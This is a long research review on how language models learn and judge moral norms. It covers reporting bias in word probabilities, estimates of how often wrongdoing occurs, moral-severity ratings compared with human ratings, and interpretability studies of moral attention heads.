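In 2020, Shwartz and Choi tested whether disconfirmed expectations could help the language models of the time. They used COPA, a set of questions that describe an event and ask which of two possible causes or effects is more plausible. In one question, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the options are that she lost her appetite or poured milk in the bowl. The basic method joined the event to each option with a phrase such as "As a result" and chose the option whose sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The extended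 method added sentences that expressed a disconfirmed expectation, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". Such a sentence should be more probable when it negates the right answer, because the girl keeping her appetite is surprising only if she was expected to lose it.

| Model | Accuracy, basic method | Accuracy with disconfirmed expectations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-2, small | 58% | 59% |
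| GPT-2, XL | 61% | 60% |
| XLNet, small | 55% | 49% |
| XLNet, large | 43% | 42% |

Adding the sentences lowered accuracy for four of the five models. Shwartz and Choi found that the models often mishandled negation. One model gave a high score to a passage in which someone ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. It associated onions with watering eyes but was insensitive to "not".

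The result is now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2018 and 2019, and even with the basic method the best of them scored only six points above the 55% that comes from always giving the more common answer. The test was also too narrow to measure learning from indirect evidence, because it presented disconfirmed expectations only when the models were answering, while the argument about apologies concerns what a model learns from millions of such sentences during training. A model could have learned from "he didn't even apologise" that people expect apologies and still mishandle a negated sentence in a test.

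### Right and wrong in models trained on text

Early evidence that models do pick up moral norms came from BERT, a model that learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?". BERT represents each question as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers then calculated the direction in which these points differed most. The moral score of any new phrase is its position along that direction:

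score(u) = u · m

Here u is the phrase's representation and m is the direction. The scores were scaled so that "kill people" received −1, then compared with people's yes-or-no answers to the same questions. The correlation was 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 people online, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores also depended somewhat on context, with −1.0 for killing people and 0.4 for killing time. In 966 pairs of statements that differed in a detail, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person, the more acceptable statement scored higher 84% of the time.

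Schramowski and colleagues chose the verbs using earlier findings about which actions score as positive, neutral or negative. With randomly chosen verbs, the resulting direction matched human answers moderately or not at all. BERT's representations therefore contained the moral information, but finding it required some prior knowledge of right and wrong. The study also can't show whether BERT learned these norms indirectly or from direct statements, because books and encyclopedias contain explicit statements that killing and stealing are wrong.

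In the published examples, BERT's scores for stealing, harming and killing were close to the human ones. But it scored several harmless or kind acts far too low, giving 0.1 to helping old people and 0.2 to having savings, where people gave between 0.8 and 1.0. One would expect this if text said more about wrongs than about ordinary decency. The scaling may also be partly responsible, since a good act could reach 1 only if it lay as far from zero as killing people does. Greeting someone scored 0.8, well above helping at 0.5, so it is unclear whether the direction measured morality or approval of any kind.

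*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines this question in 14 more recent models. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", the parts that determine its answer might respond to moral content, to judgments by any kind of norm, or just to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases with a better and a worse version. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concerned prudence, etiquette, taste or the use of evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose of the pairs rated them, and 227 pairs passed. On a 0 to 3 scale of moral relevance, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the other pairs 0.2.

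The researchers studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each pair, they ran a model on the worse version but copied in one head's output from the better version, then measured how much the answer shifted. They repeated this for every head to calculate each one's share of the total effect. In each model, they tracked ten heads that had been identified as moral in an earlier search using different phrases.

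These ten heads were not specific to morality. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Without "morally" in the prompt, their share was also the same for phrases about norms and phrases about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. But they contributed to moral judgment. On 400 short scenarios from another dataset, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

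Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns in a model's internal state that a separate program extracts. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a phrase about a harvest that ended in "is morally" as for a moral phrase, and nearly inactive for moral phrases without the word. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on heads because the extracted features captured little of what changed between the two versions of a pair.

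The models can still distinguish morality from manners. When Liga and colleagues had them complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, the models gave the highest probability to the same kind of norm as the annotators for 81 to 92% of the prompts, where guessing would give 20%. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the internal direction for moral words weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11% and other judgments by less or not at all. The models thus distinguish kinds of norm but use largely the same internal mechanism to judge by all of them. This would be consistent with learning from praise and blame, because people use words such as "wrong" and "bad" for cruelty, rudeness and carelessness alike.

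The models also handled norms that few people would write down as rules. When given only a phrase followed by "is", they favoured positive words more for the better version in 94 to 97% of the pairs. Hardly any text can contain the explicit rule that one shouldn't mock a crying child at a playground. The models must have generalised, either from broader rules about kindness or from the way people write about cruelty, but the study wasn't designed to determine which.

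Seven of the 14 models were base models, and the other seven were the same models after training to follow instructions. The effects on moral pairs were distributed across the heads in much the same way before and after that training, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so most of the distribution came from text prediction. In four of the seven model pairs, all among the smaller ones, the later training made the effects 13 to 48% smaller overall.

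## Frequency: how common a model takes wrongdoing to be

A model's view of how common a wrong is can mean the probability it gives to words that describe the wrong, the wrong's place in its ranking of events by likelihood, or the number it gives when asked how often the wrong happens.

The probabilities a model assigns to words can disagree with its answers to direct questions about frequency. Suppose a model filling the gap in "The treasurer ___ the club's money" gives "stole" a probability of 30% and "counted" 5%. Asked which happens more often, it answers counting, and asked how many of 1,000 club treasurers steal in a given year, it answers five. These results are consistent, because writers seldom mention a treasurer and the club's money together unless something has happened to the money. So 30% could be an excellent forecast of the missing word, but it would be a mistake to read it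 as the share of treasurers who steal.

The relevant measure depends on how the model is used. A model that writes stories draws on its word probabilities and may produce a great many treasurers who steal. A club deciding whether to require two signatures on every cheque needs the model's numerical estimate of how often treasurers steal.

### Word probabilities for everyday actions

Shwartz and Choi's paper on disconfirmed expectations also contains the original comparison of word probabilities with real frequencies. They took about 20 actions, from thinking and breathing to being murdered, and used published American statistics to estimate how often each happens in a lifetime of 78.5 years. At 23,040 breaths a day, a person breathes about 660 million times. About one death in 229 is a murder, so the average person is murdered 0.004 times. They then expressed each action's frequency as a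 share of the total.

To get comparable shares from the models, Shwartz and Choi had BERT and RoBERTa fill the blank in four sentences: "The person is ___", "The person ___", "People are ___" and "All people ___". GPT-2 can only continue a text, so they had it predict the next word after similar openings. They gave each verb its highest score from any of the sentences. They also counted the verbs that follow "person is" or "person" in the Google collection of web text. The table gives some of the resulting shares.

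| Action | Real share | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 52.6% | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Breathing | 24.2% | 0.35% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Being arrested | under 0.0000001% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0.25% |
| Being murdered | under 0.0000001% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.13% |
| Being abused | under 0.0000001% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| Being raped | under 0.0000001% | 0.04% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 0.01% |

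RoBERTa gave all four grim events a larger share than they had in the web text. Shwartz and Choi suggest that this comes from its training on web pages, where newsworthy events are common. BERT did the same for all but arrests. In "The person is ___", its most probable verb was "killed", at 7.5%, just ahead of "married".

GPT-2 looks much better in the table, but mainly because the actions that Shwartz and Choi list add up to only about 4% of its total. Comparing two actions within each source avoids this problem. Being murdered scores 9.7 times as high as breathing in RoBERTa, 8.5 times in the web text, 4.6 times in GPT-2 and 2.5 times in BERT. In reality there are about 150 billion breaths for every murder, so all four are far off as estimates of frequency. GPT-2 and BERT are somewhat less distorted than the web text, and RoBERTa is slightly more distorted.

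### The divergence from reality

Shwartz and Choi summarise the distance between each source and the real world in one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ W(x) × ln(W(x) ÷ M(x))

W(x) is the real share of action x, M(x) is its share in the model or the web text, and the sum runs over all actions. D is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The published values of D are 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. All three models thus appear further from the real shares than the web counts are, which is why Shwartz and Choi conclude that models amplify reporting bias for rare events.

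These figures measure very little about wrongdoing, though. The formula weights each action by its real share, and thinking, breathing and blinking make up 89% of the real total. RoBERTa's low score for thinking contributes 2.16 to its divergence of 3.08, while its inflated score for murder contributes about −0.00000000004. Murder affects the result only indirectly, by reducing the share left for actions such as thinking and breathing.

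The published divergence for BERT is also probably wrong. The scores that Shwartz and Choi list reproduce the published divergences for RoBERTa and GPT-2 if the missing score for talking is inferred from the remainder. The same calculation for BERT gives about 1.6, well below the figure for the web counts, which would make BERT the closest of the four to reality. RoBERTa and GPT-2 also score zero for blinking, which makes the divergence infinite, so their published figures can be reproduced only by leaving blinking out, which is lenient towards both models. The individual scores are therefore safer evidence than the divergences.

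In Shwartz and Choi's test, the category "murdered" also includes the word "killed", which covers accidents and wars. The test mixes yearly rates of arrest and injury with lifetime figures for other events, although this hardly matters when the errors are many orders of magnitude. The wording of the test sentences probably matters more. They use "the person", where people usually write "she" or a name. "The person" may be more common in police statements and first-aid manuals, which are more likely to describe someone who is dead or under arrest. Four templates are too few to show how much the results depend on this wording. The test also covers wrongs only from the victim's side and includes no lies, thefts or broken promises. Shwartz and Choi point out that model scores do not represent frequencies, although people often use them as a proxy for plausibility.

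### Ranking events by plausibility

It might be fairer to test only whether a model ranks events in the right order. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, gave five models 1,215 pairs of sentences that differed as little as possible and checked whether the more plausible sentence got the higher probability. It almost always did for pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models did less well, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

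Nearly all questions about moral frequency belong to the harder kind, because they concern possible events, such as a nurse stealing from a patient, rather than impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. To rank the theft correctly, a model has to compare it with other possible events, most of which are more common, and Kauf and colleagues found that rankings of this kind were less reliable. They also found that the scores partly followed surface features of a sentence and carried over less well to a sentence with the same meaning in different words. A model might therefore rank "embezzled the funds" and "took the money" quite differently.

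In each of these pairs the better sentence described something typical, so a model could succeed by favouring typical events without knowing what is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones when typicality doesn't help. It used 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin with 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In the hardest condition, the possible sentence ended in a word unrelated to its topic and the impossible one in a related word, as in "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". No model did better than chance in this condition, and some did worse. Larger models often had no advantage.

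The brake gets a high probability because brakes and cars occur in the same texts. Words about crime also occur together, such as "suspect", "stolen", "police" and "victim". A sentence about a banker who embezzles funds may well get a higher probability than one about a banker who waters a fern, simply because bankers, funds and embezzlement are mentioned in the same texts. Michaelov and colleagues did not test moral examples, so this is an inference from their results.

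Both studies derive the ranking from word probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues chose base models because they wanted to know what models use when predicting words, not how well they answer questions. A model that gives the brake a higher probability might still answer correctly if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

### Estimates of how selfish people are

Assistants can directly answer questions about how common wrongdoing is, and the closest thing to a check of their answers against real conduct is a study of sharing money. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) collected the instructions of 108 experiments with the dictator game, in which one person receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another. They showed each set of instructions to GPT-4 and asked how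 1,000 people in the country concerned would choose.

In the 94 standard games, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It overestimated their generosity in 74 of the games. The error was largest at the extremes. In the 41 experiments with a full breakdown, 34.7% of people kept everything (GPT-4 predicted 22.3%) and 8.5% gave everything away (GPT-4 predicted 21.6%). In versions that also let players take money from the other person, players took money on average, but GPT-4 predicted that they would give some.

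Six of the experiments offered only an all-or-nothing choice, described with a different verb in each. When the selfish option was to "steal", 29% of people declined it, while GPT-4 predicted that 55% would. When the generous option was to "boost" the other person, 5% chose it, while GPT-4 predicted 37%. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would deter more people than the other verbs, but it underestimated how many would choose to steal anyway.

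These errors are the opposite of what reporting bias would suggest. If GPT-4 had taken the proportions of news and fiction at face value, it would probably have predicted too much selfishness. Capraro and colleagues offer two explanations, a positive bias in the training text or an effect of post-training, but could not decide between them without access to the base model. The result held when they used only experiments published before 2021 or only those from English-speaking countries. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol reported in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (2025) that GPT-4o also underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

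The rules of the dictator game let a player keep the money, so keeping it isn't a transgression, even when it is labelled "steal". The game shows how selfish an assistant expects strangers in a laboratory to be, which is limited evidence of how common it takes fraud or perjury to be.

### What is right and what people do

An assistant that predicts too much generosity may be describing what people ought to do rather than what they do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines whether current assistants distinguish the two. Each prompt describes someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime has one of four levels of severity, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Six assistants, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered yes or no to one of three questions: whether it is right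 to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the assistant itself would report it.

The assistants answered that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases and that they would do it about as often, but that people report the crime in only about half. One prompt described a person whose best friend was burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report the friend but predicted that people wouldn't, because of loyalty and the pain of betraying someone close. The assistants predicted less reporting when the witness had a closer relationship with the culprit and more when the crime was more severe, in line with earlier research on human witnesses.

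So these assistants can distinguish an injunctive norm from a descriptive one, at least when the question makes clear which it is asking about. Their descriptive answers may still be inaccurate. "About half" is the share of prompts that got a yes, not the assistants' estimate of how many witnesses come forward. An assistant that estimated that 60% of people report strangers and 40% report relatives could answer yes to every prompt about strangers and no to every prompt about relatives.

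*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* also has no data on what witnesses to these crimes do. Four people judged whether someone should report the crime in 80 of the scenarios. The predictions agreed fairly well with these answers, but judgments about what someone should do are a poor check on predictions of behaviour. Because all the questions are about reporting a wrong, the results can't show how common the assistants take assault, fraud or burglary to be.

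Not every model shows the gap between what it judges right and what it predicts people will do, either. In a further comparison, four versions of OLMo, an open model, predicted reporting on between 11% and 78% of prompts. One version predicted reporting more often (75%) than it judged reporting right (58%).

### What post-training does to predictions

All four versions of OLMo had gone through post-training, so they can't show what the base model would have predicted. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained counterpart, using 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether a product is good, and the buyer decides whether to trust the message. In another, the prisoner's dilemma, two players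 each choose whether to cooperate or exploit the other.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of play so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They calculated how closely these probabilities correlated with what people had done. The base model did better in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons, and the post-trained model in the other 22. Base models still did better about five times as often as post-trained models when both received the prompt in the same format.

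Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions away from behaviour people exhibit, such as retaliation and bluffing, and towards behaviour they endorse. This would fit GPT-4's generous predictions about the dictator game. But the post-trained models did better when there was no history to learn from. They came out ahead about four times as often in single-round games, about twice as often in choices between lotteries, and also in the first round of longer games. The dictator game is a single decision without a history, so the results don't straightforwardly apply to it.

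"Normative" is also ambiguous, because a prediction can become more normative in the economist's sense while becoming less flattering to human beings. In the single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is for both players to exploit each other.

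Correlation also ignores the overall level of the predictions. Adding 20 percentage points to every predicted chance of cooperation would leave the correlation unchanged. The study is good evidence that post-training changes how well models predict which people will cooperate and when, but it can't show whether either kind of model predicts too much or too little cooperation overall.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, look for a tilt in the level itself. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, business, everyday projects, health habits and public policy, and asked 16 assistants for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the corresponding bad one. One scenario concerns a person who has begun exercising at home three times a week; the two questions ask how likely it is that the person will still be doing so later, and how likely that they won't. The score is

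skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

with both probabilities in per cent. Consistent answers give zero. Cho and Koshiyama read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen assistants scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

The score alone can't support that reading, because it stays the same when the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes are swapped. An assistant that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. The breakdown of a smaller set of runs shows that this problem occurs in practice. GPT-5.4 scored +9.7, but its average was 4.2 points above 50 for good outcomes and 5.5 points above 50 for bad ones. It gave too much probability to both, and if anything slightly more to the bad. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge the pattern in GPT-5.4-mini,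 which they describe as inflating both sides.

With that reservation, *OptimismBench* suggests that post-training has no single effect on such answers. In 11 comparisons of a base model with its chat version, the score fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. The scenarios have no known true answers, and Cho and Koshiyama did not put them to people, so the scores measure consistency, not accuracy. None of the listed topics is a moral wrong, but the paired questions would be easy to adapt to wrongdoing. For example, an assistant might put the chance that a colleague keeps a promise at 80% and the chance that the colleague breaks it at 35%. These add up to more than 100%, so neither would be a reliable estimate of how often people break promises.

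### Real rates of lying and cheating

No published study seems to have compared a model's estimates of how common lying, theft or cheating are with measured rates. It is therefore unknown whether models overestimate these rates when asked.

Studies have measured some of the real rates. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises experiments in which people could gain by lying, for instance by misreporting a die roll that nobody else saw. The proportion who were completely honest usually fell between 40% and nearly 70%, although one study found almost no cheating. A review of several common tasks put the rate of cheating at about 50%. Participants in *From vulnerability to duplicity* reported telling an average of 2.89 white lies and 0.69 big lies a day. Most reported only a few, and the averages are accurate only if participants reported their lies honestly. People who reported more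 big lies cheated more on a word puzzle, but the correlation was weak, at 0.15.

A researcher could give an assistant the instructions of these experiments and ask how many of 1,000 participants would cheat, as Capraro and colleagues did for the dictator game. The main difficulty is that the published results may be in the model's training data. A correct answer might then be recalled from a psychology paper and reveal nothing about what the model learned about human honesty from the rest of the corpus. New experiments run after the model's training cutoff would avoid this problem. Testing the base model on the same tasks would help separate what the model learned from text from what post-training changed.

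## Severity: how grave a model takes a wrong to be

Moral severity is how grave a wrong is, or how grave someone judges it to be. It is separate from frequency. Murder, for example, is much rarer than queue-jumping and much worse. People can judge the two separately. In a 1983 study described in Warr's *Public Perceptions and Reactions to Violent Offending and Victimization*, Seattle residents scored offences from 0 to 10, once for seriousness and once for the risk of becoming a victim. Murder averaged 9.66 for seriousness and 1.29 for risk, while being approached by people begging for money averaged 2.15 for seriousness and 6.73 for risk.

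How serious people think a crime is depends on both how wrong and how harmful they think it is. Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, separated these two judgments using answers from 336 Dallas residents. Ratings of a crime's seriousness generally followed whichever people judged greater, its wrongness or its harm, but a substantial minority saw no moral difference between crimes and went by harm alone. "How serious is it?" and "How wrong is it?" can therefore get different answers, and researchers studying models mostly ask the second.

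Severity is also separate from the strength of the words used to describe an act. A restaurant review may call cold soup unforgivable, while a court judgment describes a killing in flat, technical prose. A model that judged severity by the strength of the language would misjudge both.

### Why reported wrongs are graver than average

News coverage favours murder over less serious kinds of event. The same preference could distort how grave a model takes a single kind of offence to be, if people write mostly about the worst assaults, thefts and lies.

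In an invented example, 90 of every 100 offences of some kind are minor, 9 are moderate and 1 is grave. People report 1% of the minor ones, 10% of the moderate ones and all of the grave ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 such offences.

| Invented example | Offences | Chance of a report | Reports | Share of offences | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 1% | 9 | 90% | 32% |
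| Moderate | 90 | 10% | 9 | 9% | 32% |
| Grave | 10 | 100% | 10 | 1% | 36% |

Grave cases make up 1% of offences but about 36% of reports. If minor offences score 1, moderate ones 2 and grave ones 4 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, the average offence scores 1.1 and the average report scores 2.4.

Reporting bias shifts the average gravity of a wrong in a corpus more when cases of that wrong vary more in gravity. Rottman and Young (2019) had 426 adults judge pairs of harmful acts and pairs of impure acts. The acts in each pair differed only in dose, such as doing something "occasionally" or "regularly". A higher dose made the harms seem much worse but made considerably less difference to the impure acts. A corpus that favours high doses should therefore exaggerate the gravity of harms more than that of impurity.

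Selection of this kind doesn't change the descriptions that do get written, however. An account of a stabbing still mentions the knife, so a model can learn which details make an assault grave even if shoving rarely appears in its training text. The assistants in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* responded to such details. The graver the crime, the more often they predicted that people would report the culprit, judged reporting to be right, and answered that they would do it themselves.

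The distortion should be largest when a model is given only the name of an offence, such as "assault", and has to fill in the rest. Blum-West (1985), in *Seriousness of Crime*, interviewed 50 heads of households about ten briefly described crimes and found that people also imagined offenders, victims and circumstances that the descriptions did not mention, often picturing the worst case. If a model did the same, that alone would not show that its training text was the cause. A better test would compare the model's rating of the word "assault" alone with its average rating of assaults sampled from police records and its average rating of assaults sampled from news stories.

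### Two opposite predictions

Even if the selection were known exactly, it could make a learner's judgments either harsher or more lenient. The learner might treat the reported cases as typical and judge the whole category to be graver. Or it might compare other cases with the reported ones and judge minor offences to be trivial. In the invented example, a moderate offence is worse than 90% of all offences but only 32% of the reported ones.

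Experiments on people support both predictions. Geiser, Silver and Small (2025), in *Reluctance to Downplay*, asked 1,168 Americans to judge two real cases of sexual misconduct. More than 80 women had accused a film producer of violent assault, and five had accused a comedian of milder misconduct. On a 0-to-10 punishment scale, participants gave the comedian 4.92 if they judged him first and 5.49 if they had just judged the producer. Support for banning him from the entertainment industry rose from 64% to 70%. Judging the graver case first thus made the lesser one look worse, or at least made people treat it more harshly.

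Geiser and colleagues think that people fear seeming to play down a bad act. A base model has no reputation to protect, but it could imitate the pattern in text written by people who do, and post-training could strengthen the pattern if raters prefer answers that condemn firmly.

Evidence for the yardstick comes from *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*. In this study, Rodríguez and Blanco (2016) showed students five short descriptions of offences in sequence, with the range of prison terms for each. They report a contrast effect, in which an offence seems less severe beside graver ones and more severe beside milder ones. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, Aldrovandi, Wood and Brown (2013) propose a model in which people judge how serious a crime is by its rank among the cases they compare it with. Under that model, the moderate offence in the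 example would seem much less grave.

How often people encounter a wrong can also affect how severely they judge it. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found, in seven experiments with 3,301 people, that participants judged a transgression less severely after repeatedly encountering the same description of it. That would make heavily reported wrongs look milder. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* found that people consider an act more acceptable when more different individuals do it, although in the main experiment the effect was clear only for initially neutral acts.

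Reporting bias could lead a model to rate wrongs as either more or less grave than people do, so almost any gap between model and human ratings can be made to fit the hypothesis. A result bears on the hypothesis only if it connects the ratings to which cases get written about, for instance by training the same model on differently selected reports. Comparing finished models with people can show whether there is a gap to explain, but not whether reporting bias explains it.

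### Models and people rating the same wrongs

The broadest comparison is *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025). It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis gave 21 assistants 116 short scenes, each of which mainly violates one of these concerns or only breaks a convention. The assistants rated each scene from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and Kirgis compared their ratings with an earlier survey of Americans.

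| Concern | Example | Models' average, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A teenager laughs at an amputee | More severe |
| Fairness | A student copies answers in an exam | More severe |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée which party to join | More severe |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his firm's bad year | Less severe, with the largest gap |
| Authority | A girl takes the car against her father's orders | Less severe |
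| Sanctity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it | Less severe |
| Convention only | Someone refuses to replace an old rotary phone | Near zero for most models |

If text made every category look graver, all the model ratings would be higher than people's, and if it made ordinary cases look trivial, they would all be lower. Either effect could explain the mixed pattern only with extra assumptions about which wrongs text exaggerates. Rottman and Young's finding about dose could help explain why care ratings rise more than sanctity ratings, but not why sanctity ratings fall, and it doesn't cover loyalty.

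The near-zero ratings for breaches of convention look more promising, because a rotary phone is trivial compared with a murder, but "not at all wrong" is also a sensible rating for such a breach. The few people who do object can only pull the human average up from zero. The assistants from Meta and xAI also rated these scenes at least as severely as people did. Since large developers all train on a great deal of web text, differences between their assistants are more likely to come from the developers' other choices.

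Kirgis also found that ratings from the same developer's models clustered together, and that larger, more capable models were further from the human averages. The clustering is consistent with an effect of post-training, but Kirgis says the study can't establish where in training the differences arise. Among other things, he suggests that scenes about loyalty often set it against honesty, which developers deliberately reward.

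Whether models have a stable ranking of wrongs is also uncertain. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of scenes from the same collection and asked which violation was worse. The choices form a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that a model that treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C also treats A as worse than C. The researchers tested each model on 12 sets of scenes, made up of six levels of severity, each with the pairs in two orders.

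In 36 of the 60 sets, the models' choices fit a single ranking when the worse violation in each pair needed a probability of only one half. When it needed nine-tenths, only 8 sets fit one. Swapping which scene came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one set of scenes, the swap moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in the ranking of xAI's Grok. People show such order effects too.

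Averaging hid the instability. When Wasson and colleagues pooled the sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking much like most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Kirgis asked about each scene in a separate query, so the order of a pair can't have affected his ratings, but his averages could still hide other kinds of inconsistency. The instability may be smaller in current use, because Wasson and colleagues took the models' answers before any reasoning.

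### Rewording an act

Average ratings can match well even when a model has misunderstood an act. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered a few words or letters in each of 30 short descriptions so that the meaning changed sharply. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. All the instructions included a warning that some acts would seem bizarre and that this was not an error.

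| Act: original / reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Closing the lift on an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Setting traps for stray cats / for rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |

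GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original acts correlated with people's at 0.99. Rewording the acts changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded acts was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Ratings from Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned on answers from psychology experiments, changed more than GPT-4o-mini's, by 1.18 and 1.25 points, though often on different items from people's.

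Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording more than from similar meaning. That would be one way for text to distort severity, because a model would treat an act as graver when its description shares words with accounts of cruelty. But models also err towards leniency, as with the rightfully convicted prisoners, so the error doesn't depend on text containing too many wrongs. None of the four models is strong by current standards, and a better model may well judge the mosquito example correctly.

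For the original versions, the published ratings of the 14 wrongs average −2.75 for people and −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. People's ratings ranged from −1.96 for whipping a pony to −3.49 for shaking a baby until it nearly died, while GPT-4o-mini's all fell within about half a point of the negative end of the scale. The correlation of 0.99 does not reflect this difference in level.

GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the 16 good acts as well as the wrongs, giving the good acts an average of 3.69 against people's 2.99. This counts against the explanation that the model learned mainly from the worst cases, although a model that had done so might well exaggerate wrongs in this way. The spread of ratings also counts against it. People disagreed, which pulls their averages towards the middle, while the model gave nearly the same number each time. The model exaggerated wrongs by 1.1 points and good acts by 0.7,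 and only that difference suggests an effect specific to wrongdoing.

### Other explanations for the ratings

Post-training is the most obvious rival explanation, since every model in these comparisons had been through it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. It found that the base models' internal states already separated care, fairness and the other concerns in a way that matched human labels, and that post-training altered this structure selectively. Text alone can therefore teach a model to tell disloyalty from cruelty, but this doesn't settle how grave the model takes each to be. Testing both versions of a model on Kirgis's scenes could help answer that.

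Ratings also depend on who seems to be asking. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, held 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each, the user first talked about their work in one of 20 professions, without expressing any moral view, and then asked how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100. Gemini rated killing 99.5 on average, with little variation. Ratings for breaking the law differed by up to 21.7 points between professions in Gemini and 36.2 in GPT-4.1-mini. With some users, such as judges and repossession agents, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing.

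The training text was the same in every conversation, so reporting bias alone can't explain these shifts. They may arise partly because "breaking the law" covers everything from parking offences to massacres, and the user's profession suggests which laws are at issue. Fourie and colleagues included a profession in every condition because the models guessed one even in neutral pilot conversations. It is therefore unclear which rating, if any, to compare with a human average. When an act is described vaguely, a gap of a few points between a model's rating and people's ratings could come entirely from the framing of the conversation.

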